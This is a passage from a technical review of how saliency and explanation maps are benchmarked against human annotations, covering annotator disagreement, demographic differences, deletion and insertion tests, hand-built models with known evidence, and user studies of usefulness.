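These are totals over many images, so they don't show how much of a single map is personal. Xu, Gao and colleagues measured this better in *Personalized Saliency and Its Prediction* (2017), where 30 students viewed each of 1,600 images four times within a week. Maps from the same person correlated at 0.556, and maps from different people at 0.446.

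If both figures compare single viewings, about 45% of the variance in one map is common to everyone, 11% is specific to the viewer and recurs, and 44% changes from one viewing to the next. Only about a fifth of the difference between one person's map and other people's is then stable, and averaging is the right treatment for the rest. The stable share may be even smaller for ordinary photographs, because Xu and colleagues chose images with several salient objects so that their viewers would differ.

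Their correlation between people is also more than twice the single-viewer reliability of about 0.2 inferred from the museum and laboratory curves. Taken at face value, it means five viewers would be enough for a reliability of 0.8. Differences in images, viewing times and blurring could all contribute to the gap.

Viewers disagree more about some objects than others. Attention to fish tanks varied sevenfold across seven of the viewers. Xu and colleagues describe interest in faces as similar across participants, but the highest of the seven values was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the lowest, which fits with Linka and de Haas's results.

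A new group with new equipment can also produce quite different average maps. In *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction*, Wu, Konermann and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking glasses to record where nine people looked in 300 photographs from the MIT1003 collection. Their average maps correlated at 0.50 with the original maps, which came from 15 people and a laboratory eye tracker. Wu and colleagues conclude that average maps transfer between devices when the images are fairly simple. That seems generous, because the single-observer baseline they cite for the full collection is slightly higher, at 0.53.

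### Age, gender and skill

Stable differences between individuals matter more if they correlate with group membership, because a benchmark built mostly on annotations from one group will then be wrong about others in a predictable direction. *Saliency models perform best for women's and young adults' fixations* (Strauch, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 21 gaze models predicted where 1,600 museum visitors looked in one picture. The models did best for women and for people aged 18 to 29, who are also the most common participants in psychological research.

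The gender gap was tiny, averaging 0.017 on NSS, where a map of everyone's fixations scored 0.709. A simple map of the tendency to look at the centre showed almost the same gap, 0.018. The models' gap may therefore arise just because they also favour the centre, which matches women's gaze slightly better than men's. Age made a bigger difference: after adjusting for how predictable each age group's gaze was, the models captured 19 percentage points more of the achievable score for people aged 24 to 29 than for children aged 6 to 11. These results come from a single picture, so the gaps could be much larger or smaller for other images.

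Saliency maps can also vary with skill. In *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 235 people answered questions about 27 charts while making BubbleView click maps. The maps of people who answered a question correctly overlapped more with one another (average pairwise IoU of 0.320) than the maps of those who answered incorrectly (0.245). People who scored in the top quarter on a test of basic chart reading also paid more attention to titles and axis labels than those in the bottom quarter.

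The low scorers did not form a second group with its own pattern. High scorers' maps tended to resemble the high scorers' average, but on two of the three tests, low scorers' maps were no closer to the low scorers' average than other people's maps were. This may be because there are only a few good ways to read a chart but many ways to misread it. If so, an average of everyone's maps would lean towards the skilled readers, since their clicks fall in the same places. In the office example, by contrast, averaging mixes two coherent views.

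### Four annotators and one threshold

In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to recognise drowning from CT scans taken after death. Four radiological technologists outlined the signs of drowning in 150 images. The researchers kept each person's outlines separate and compared them with explanation maps from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. They counted an IoU of at least 0.5 as consistent.

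| Network | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

By these median scores, AlexNet's maps fail against the first two annotators and pass against the other two. But the three networks rank in the same order whichever annotator's maps are used.

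Annotator 1 marked significantly smaller areas than the others. AlexNet's maps covered 67% or 68% of the area each annotator outlined, but the share of the maps inside that area ranged from 55% for annotator 1 to 72% for annotator 4. This suggests the annotators mostly agreed on where to mark but differed on how much to mark, which strongly affects whether a map passes a fixed IoU threshold.

The four annotators might have differed more if they had been fully independent. They all worked from the autopsy and radiology reports and revised their outlines after comments from the same supervisor. Zeng and colleagues deliberately kept the remaining differences to reflect how much interpretation varies in practice.

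### Whether groups mark different words

Human maps of text can differ between groups too. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 crowd workers to choose the sentiment of a sentence or the answer to a common-sense question, then mark the words that supported their choice. The workers came from six groups, defined by two age bands and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white).

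The researchers compared highlights only where the groups had agreed on the label, so a difference couldn't simply reflect different answers. The groups still differed systematically in what they highlighted. Explanation maps from 16 language models generally matched the highlights of older and white annotators best, and agreement between the maps and people's highlights tended to fall as model size grew.

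The design makes it hard to judge how much of the disagreement comes from group membership. Each item had only one annotator from each group, so two groups' highlights for a sentence differ partly because any two people's would. To separate group differences from individual ones, researchers would need several people from the same group to mark the same sentence. The categories were also unclear, since many people whom the platform listed as Latino described themselves as white in the survey. The researchers replaced them, which made the groups more distinct than they are in the population they came from.

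Jakobsen and colleagues interpret the closer match as models being "right" for some groups' reasons more than others'. This assumes the explanation maps are faithful, which agreement with any group can't establish. As a finding about plausibility, though, the closer match means a benchmark with mostly white annotators could give higher scores than one with a more mixed panel.

### Specifying whose map it is

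A defender of consensus maps can accept this and reply that a benchmark doesn't have to represent everyone. It can specify a population and a task, such as radiologists outlining nodules, and use their average annotation as the target. In generalisability theory, this means fixing the task and sampling annotators from a defined population. A high score then supports only the claim that the explanation highlights what these people, on average, mark when they do this task.

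This reply is good when the purpose of the explanation determines the population. If radiologists will read the heat maps, their expectations matter more than those of museum visitors. Skill can also define the population if it can be tested independently. A benchmark for charts could use only the maps of people who answered correctly, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that those maps would agree better. The reply is weaker when researchers recruit whoever is available and name the population afterwards, because nothing connects the annotators to the explanation's users.

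People from a narrow population can still disagree systematically. Xu and colleagues' viewers were all students aged 20 to 25, yet they had stable personal differences. The people who outlined a screen, a desk or a whole room did the same task in the same laboratory. If researchers specify the population, readers know whose maps went into the average, but researchers still have to check whether the average resembles any individual's map.

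### Alternatives to a single average

The office example shows that an average can hide differences between groups. The table gives the correlations of three explanation maps with a large panel's consensus map and with the two groups' maps.

| What the explanation highlights | Consensus map | Computer group | Bookshelf group | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole computer | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
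| Half the computer and half the bookshelf | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All of both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first two explanations tie against the consensus map and on the average of the groups' scores. Only the separate group scores show that the first is exactly what half the population would mark and useless to the other half, while the second is a mediocre match for everyone.

The simplest alternative is to keep every person's map, as Zeng and colleagues did. This takes no extra work and lets other researchers look for groups of annotators later. But individual maps are noisy, so an explanation's scores will vary between annotators even if they all share the same underlying view. With four annotators, it is hard to tell whether one low score reflects a different opinion or carelessness.

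Modelling groups or individuals reduces that noise by pooling what similar people do. Xu and colleagues treat a person's map $P_i$ as a universal map $U$ plus a personal discrepancy $D_i$:

$$P_i(p) = U(p) + D_i(p)$$

A neural network learns to predict $D_i$ from the image and, in one version, from information about the viewer, such as gender and preferences. An explanation could then have separate scores against the universal map and the predicted maps of particular kinds of people.

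Chang and colleagues built a similar model for charts, which takes a person's chart-reading score as an input. Its predictions correlated at 0.43 to 0.46 with the maps of people it had not seen, depending on which chart-reading test supplied the score. The network it extends reached 0.35 after training on averaged maps from the same study. Chang and colleagues evaluated the model on the same 27 charts they trained it on, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on new charts. A predicted group map can also be systematically biased, as can the output of any model that imitates human gaze. Someone must choose which attributes to model. Age and ethnicity are easy to record, but the more important difference may be whether people mark computers or bookshelves.

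Researchers can also report a distribution of scores, such as the median, the spread and the lowest group average. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, do something close to this for hate-speech classifiers. They measure how well explanation maps match the words people marked, average the scores for each group $g$, and report the largest gap between any two averages:

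$$\mathrm{EFG} = \max_{g,g'} |\mu_g - \mu_{g'}|$$

The eight groups are those that posts target, such as women or refugees, but the same formula would work for groups of annotators.

The largest gap between groups should be interpreted carefully, because chance alone makes it positive. If eight groups had the same true average and each estimate had a standard error of 0.01, the expected gap would be nearly 0.03. Talukdar and colleagues recognise that small groups make the measure less certain, and report bootstrap intervals. Differences in annotator agreement can also create a gap. If annotators agree less about posts that target one group, even a perfect explanation will score lower on those posts. Researchers should therefore report each group's noise ceiling next to its score.

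The spread of scores between individual annotators also mixes opinion with noise. To separate them, a benchmark could have some annotators mark the same images again a few weeks later, and researchers could compare each person's two maps with each other and with other people's. If the two comparisons give similar correlations, the disagreement is mostly noise and one average map is enough. Separate maps for individuals or groups are worth the extra work if people agree with themselves much more than with others.

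## Whether agreement with people tracks what the model used

Whether a benchmark uses one average map or several, a high score is informative about the model only if the model relies on the parts of the image that people mark. One way to test this is to show the model only those parts and see whether it can still recognise the picture.

### People and a network classifying the same fragments

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the 60 photographs from the earlier comparison of gaze and drawing. They made four versions of each photograph, each with all but 5% blacked out. Two versions showed areas that the 25 people in that comparison had either deliberately looked at or outlined as relevant. The other two showed areas taken from Grad-CAM or XRAI maps of a ResNet-152. XRAI divides the picture into patches and ranks them using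 Integrated Gradients.

New participants saw a class label and then a fragment, and decided whether the two matched. In the harder of two such experiments, which had 24 participants, a wrong label always named the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also gave the fragments to the ResNet-152 and checked whether the right class was among its top five guesses from 365 classes.

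| Source of the visible 5% | Objects: people's errors | Objects: network correct | Landscapes: people's errors | Landscapes: network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |

Among the machine-chosen fragments, both people and the network did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. The evidence for landscapes is weak, because the network recognised only three of the 20 pictures with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. People did equally well with the two kinds of human-chosen fragments, gaze and drawing, but the network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from drawings and only seven from gaze. It recognised none of the indoor scenes from any fragment, while people's error rates on those scenes were 6% to 16%.

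The network also recognised more objects from people's drawings than from its own Grad-CAM maps. But a network can recognise a fragment on its own without having used it in the whole photograph, so this result doesn't show that the drawings captured what the network needs better than Grad-CAM did. The network had trained on photographs without black masks, and the masking seems to have interfered with recognition. When the researchers enlarged the XRAI fragments of objects, recognition got worse, even though the network was shown more of the real picture.

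Müller and colleagues suspect that the gaze fragments did badly because they were scattered blobs, whereas the drawings were mostly connected areas. If so, the shape of the mask explains part of the gap between 35% and 80%. Either way, the fact that people can recognise an object from a human map doesn't show that the network can. It is also possible that a benchmark built from drawings could be a reasonable guide to the evidence a network uses, even if one built from gaze is not.

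### Changing the score without changing the explanation method

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed the classifier. They trained a DenseNet121 on chest X-rays, then fine-tuned it on images with radiologists' outlines from CheXlocalize. The fine-tuning minimised

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\lVert E - H \rVert^2$$

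where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong diagnoses, $E$ is the explanation map, $H$ is the radiologists' outline and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. This pushed the map into the outline. For another version of the classifier, they replaced $H$ with its inverse, which pushed the map out of the outline.

They then scored Grad-CAM on separate X-rays. The hit rate is the pointing-game score, with the outline as the target. AUC here measures diagnosis, as the chance that the classifier scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it.

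| Condition | Classifier | AUC | Grad-CAM's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Tuned towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Tuned away from it | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened central chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Widened central chest | Tuned towards the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Widened central chest | Tuned away from it | 0.87 | 0.00 |

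Two classifiers that diagnosed a widened chest equally well gave Grad-CAM hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly measure the combination of model and explanation method, rather than the method alone. This weakens the usual reading of the original CheXlocalize results, in which Grad-CAM located findings less well than radiologists did. Some of the shortfall may have come from the classifier using other parts of the image.

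The abstract makes the stronger claim that the scores primarily evaluate the model. That would follow if the fine-tuning had changed which parts of the X-ray the classifier used, but nobody checked whether it had. Baniecki and colleagues note that it is possible to change explanation maps without any drop in a model's performance, and the fine-tuning may have changed the map but left the evidence behind the diagnosis much the same. In that case, a hit rate of 0.93 would measure neither the classifier's evidence nor Grad-CAM's general quality. Altering the outlined region and comparing how much each classifier's diagnosis changed would help show which happened.

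The effect was also much smaller in their larger experiment, which combined three networks with four other explanation methods, with and without pre-training on medical images. The researchers measured the share of each map's importance that fell inside the outline. This share differed by more than 0.1 between the two directions of tuning in only three of the 23 combinations with a result. The largest difference was 0.17, for a vision transformer whose AUC was almost identical in both versions. Grad-CAM may be easier to manipulate than the other methods, and the hit rate is a sensitive measure because it depends on a single point.

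### Human maps used as explanations

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result for human maps in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. They treated people's gaze maps as explanation maps and measured their faithfulness with a deletion test, like those that Tomsett and colleagues examined, and an insertion test. The insertion test adds the highest-ranked parts of an image to a blank one and records how much the model's confidence rises.

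In a comparison using 144 ImageNet photographs and two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, human gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, whether people were naming the object or explaining its label. Gaze maps from the explaining task were more faithful than those from the naming task, probably because people look at more of the relevant features when they have to explain a label.

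The researchers then turned to object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. Grad-CAM suits these models poorly because it averages the gradients over the whole image, which loses information about where each object is. Liu and colleagues therefore developed FullGrad-CAM, which multiplies each cell of a filter's grid by that cell's own gradient:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

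Here $y$ is the score of one detected object, $A^k$ is the grid for filter $k$, and $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The method rescales the maps of all the detected objects and adds them.

The human maps came from 49 people who searched for vehicles in one set of 160 driving scenes and 27 people who did so in another. On the insertion test, these maps were more faithful than the machine's maps in most cases for both detectors (Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN). The deletion test gave a similar result for Yolo-v5s. For Faster-RCNN, FullGrad-CAM seemed to do better than the human maps on deletion, but Liu and colleagues distrust that score because the detector's maps were fragmented.

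They infer that people and detectors may use similar features, and that this justifies using human maps as benchmarks. Detectors could plausibly differ from classifiers in this respect, because a classifier can label a husky from its surroundings, while a detector learns from boxes around the objects and has to locate each one. People searching for cars also look at cars, so their maps should suit a car detector fairly well.

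However, gaze maps are smooth, and a deletion or insertion test may favour smooth maps over scattered ones regardless of what the model uses. A blurred version of FullGrad-CAM would have been a useful comparison. A map that filled in the vehicles' bounding boxes would also have helped, by showing whether human attention contributes anything beyond the objects' locations.

A second analysis in the same paper gives less support for benchmarks. Liu and colleagues correlated the faithfulness of FullGrad-CAM maps with their similarity to human gaze across images. With the insertion test, the correlations were 0.18 for Yolo-v5s and 0.09 for Faster-RCNN. With the deletion test, both were slightly negative and not significant. Similarity to human gaze therefore explained at most about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. Even when human maps are better explanations than a weak method's maps, similarity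 to them may not distinguish that method's good maps from its bad ones.

The researchers also trained a version of the method, with only eight adjustable parameters, to produce maps that resemble people's. For classifiers, this made the maps more similar to human ones but slightly less faithful in most cases. For detectors, it generally improved both similarity and faithfulness. The adjustable parts included two blurring filters, so some of the gain in faithfulness may have come from smoothing.

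### Why deletion tests are imperfect judges

Since Liu and colleagues' case for human maps depends on deletion and insertion tests, any flaw in those tests affects it. A deletion test removes pixels in the order that the explanation map ranks them, in $K$ steps. If $f(x_k)$ is the model's confidence in its original answer after step $k$, the average is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)$$

A low $D$ suggests a faithful map, because the model's confidence fell sharply early in the test. The test uses the model and doesn't require human maps, so it comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a comparison with people can.

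But the result can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) points out that this choice favours explanation methods that use the same filler internally. An image full of black or random pixels is also unlike anything in the model's training data, which may itself lower the model's confidence. Some researchers retrain the model after each round of deletion to avoid this, but the retrained model may learn to use different evidence, and the test then applies to that model instead of the original.

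Deletion can also miss evidence when the model has a substitute for it. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in "wolf" if it detects either snow or a grey muzzle, and 10% confident if it detects neither. If a photograph contains both, hiding the snow leaves the classifier's confidence at 90%, so a map that ranks the snow first gets no credit.

Deletion and insertion tests can rank explanation methods differently even on the same model. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation on ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation did best on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.07 against 0.13 for both of the others. It did worst on insertion, where higher is better, scoring 0.85 against 0.87 for LIME and 0.90 for Grad-CAM. Given this result and the unstable rankings that Tomsett and colleagues found, when a human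 benchmark disagrees with a deletion test, either one could be wrong.

### Models with known evidence

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by constructing a case in which they already know the right explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two features that a "right" explanation could identify, the one that determines the label in the data and the one that influences the model's prediction. For the wolf classifier, the first is the animal and the second is the snow. Only the second can be used to test whether an explanation is faithful.

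Synthetic datasets fix which features determine the label and usually assume that the model uses the same ones. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) overlaid circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It treats a map of the whole shape as correct, reasonably assuming that a trained network relies on the shape. But a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map of that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) warns that a model is not guaranteed to learn what the dataset's designers planted. Baniecki and colleagues also cite experiments in which neural networks did not necessarily use the planted features.

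Taking the correct answer from the model instead of from people solves this problem. In a linear model, the score is a sum of terms $w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, so each feature contributes exactly $w_j x_j$. Suppose a model of film reviews gives "dull" a weight of −2 and "superb" a weight of 3. In a review that contains "dull" twice and "superb" once, "dull" contributes −4 and "superb" contributes 3. If an explanation reports different values, the mismatch must come from an error in the explanation.

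Image classifiers are rarely this simple, so some researchers set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that synthetic data gives trustworthy answers only when paired with handcrafted models, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. In *BEAM* (ICPR 2026), Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues designed convolutional networks and vision transformers for which they can calculate how much each pixel contributes.

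They tested several widely used explanation methods on these networks and found four kinds of failure. The methods were not equally faithful for pixels that counted towards a class and pixels that counted against it. They highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some instances affected the output. The methods also misrepresented non-linear relationships between input and output, and they didn't explain decisions that depended on a feature being absent. For example, if a network classifies a shape as a triangle because it has no fourth corner, the heat map has no corner to highlight.

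A human benchmark would probably miss some of these errors. If a picture contains three dogs and the classifier used only one, people asked to mark the parts that show a dog may well mark all three. A map that wrongly highlights all three would then score higher than the correct map.

Exact answers show whether a method describes the hand-built network correctly. Failure is strong evidence against the claim that the method is faithful to every network, but success is weaker evidence for it, because a trained network may spread its evidence over thousands of interacting features that a hand-built one doesn't have. Brandt and colleagues suggest that people can then use the tested methods on real tasks, but this assumes that a method's accuracy carries over to trained networks. The ranking of methods might also change if one handles simple sums well and another handles interactions better.

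Even when the answer is known, researchers still have to choose a score, and *The Blame Problem* notes that the results are highly sensitive to how they measure similarity between the explanation and the answer.

### Whether explanations help people predict the model

Usefulness is a third criterion, separate from plausibility and faithfulness, because an explanation can be faithful without helping anyone. Colin and colleagues measured it by testing whether people could learn to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people, and about 240 in each of three scenarios passed screening. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this process twice. The utility score compares the accuracy of people who studied heat maps with that of people who never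 saw one, so 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Explanation method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first scenario, the classifier relied on the background, as in the original wolf experiment. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people without maps. In the fox scenario, no method helped people predict the answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which regions the classifier used but not which features it detected there, so it helps little when both species have similar features in the same places.

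Faithfulness, as measured by deletion, did not predict usefulness, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. But the comparison has only six explanation methods per scenario, the methods differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, and deletion tests have problems. The result therefore doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to users.

Kares and colleagues looked at whether a saliency map's agreement with people's annotations predicts how useful the map is. Each of the 166 participants saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants estimated the classifier's accuracy and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. The table includes the share of each map's importance that fell inside boxes people had drawn around the object.

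| Explanation method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Share of importance inside human boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 0.44 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM helped people most, even though it had the lowest agreement with the boxes. Guided backpropagation had the highest agreement and the best results on four of the study's seven metrics, which also covered faithfulness, complexity and stability. Participants reported similar trust and satisfaction for all three methods.

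Agreement with people looked more useful for comparing classes within a single method. Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy better for classes whose maps fell more inside the human-drawn boxes. This relationship was significant for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation but not for LIME. An increase of 0.1 in the share of the map inside the boxes was associated with an error 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller. Kares and colleagues suggest that, of the metrics, agreement with human boxes may be the most promising substitute for user studies.

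That result comes from only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. It therefore probably overstates the certainty, for the same reason that adding annotators can't make up for having few images. People may also assume that a classifier is accurate whenever its map falls on the object. They would then do well on the classes where this is true, whether or not the map is faithful.

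Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problems of appearance and intuition. They showed 200 people wiggly lines in which a hidden peak or valley determined a simulated AI's answer. A heat map highlighted part of each line, and the researchers controlled how much of the highlighted region overlapped with that peak or valley. The maps otherwise looked alike. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

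| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness mattered, since people given maps with 70% overlap or less did little better than guessing. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and lowering overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Even with perfect maps, many participants stayed near chance and most couldn't name the pattern. So a correct map can be useless to some readers, and improving a faithfulness score may not help users if the maps are already very good or still very bad.

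Baer and colleagues chose a task in which people had no expectations about where to look, so plausibility could not affect the results. People do have such expectations about a photograph of a dog, so a saliency map that highlights a plausible but wrong region could mislead them more than a shifted band on a line plot would.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

Human maps can validly rank explanation methods by faithfulness if they put the methods in the same order as known answers about what the model used. The correlation bound shows that this depends on how much the model's evidence differs from people's. An experiment to settle the question would therefore vary that difference while keeping the images, human maps and explanation methods the same.

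Researchers could render scenes on a computer, each with an object that people would mark and a second cue that they wouldn't, such as the texture of the ground. They would then build a series of classifiers that give weight $1-d$ to the object and $d$ to the second cue. The correct map for each classifier is

$$M_d = (1-d)\,M_{\text{object}} + d\,M_{\text{cue}}$$

At $d=0$ the classifier uses only what people mark, and at $d=1$ it uses nothing they mark. For each value of $d$, the researchers would rank the explanation methods by similarity to the human maps and by similarity to $M_d$, then correlate the two rankings. The human maps are the same for every classifier, so if the correlation falls as $d$ grows, noise in those maps can't be the reason.

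One hypothetical method always highlights the object, whatever the classifier does. Another highlights what the classifier used but makes errors, so its maps correlate at 0.8 with the correct ones. Suppose that the human maps match $M_{\text{object}}$ exactly, that $M_{\text{object}}$ and $M_{\text{cue}}$ have equal variance and are uncorrelated, and that the second method's errors are unrelated to either. The correlations are then as follows:

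| $d$ | Object method, human map | Classifier-following method, human map | Object method, known answer | Classifier-following method, known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Scoring against the human map always ranks the method that ignores the classifier higher. According to the known answers, this ranking is correct until $d$ reaches 0.43 and wrong after that. Real methods would probably fall between these two extremes, so the experiment has to measure the value of $d$ at which the rankings start to differ.

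A test of whether agreement with people tracks what the model used would need many explanation methods. With seven, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so a fairly high value could easily arise by chance. With 20, as in PASTA, it is 0.23. At least one method should be a control that ignores the model, such as an edge detector. The human maps should come from both gaze and drawing, because the ResNet-152 responded so differently to the two. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers construct reference answers, similarly recommends creating several reference answers for the same problem and comparing the results on each.

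Hand-built classifiers would give exact values of $d$, but the result might not hold for trained ones. A second series should therefore use networks trained on the same scenes, varying how reliably the second cue predicts the label from one network to the next. Researchers could estimate $d$ for each network by re-rendering a scene with a different object or ground texture and measuring how much the output changes. Re-rendering leaves no blacked-out patches in the image, so it avoids the main weakness of deletion tests. It would show which of the two regions mattered more to a trained network, though it wouldn't give an exact map.

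If, for example, the two rankings stayed close up to a $d$ of 0.4, human maps could acceptably replace known answers for any classifier that relies mostly on what people mark. If the rankings diverged at 0.1, human maps would work only for classifiers that hardly differ from people. To apply either result to ordinary photographs, researchers would need to estimate the classifier's $d$, which they could do by editing the object and the background separately.
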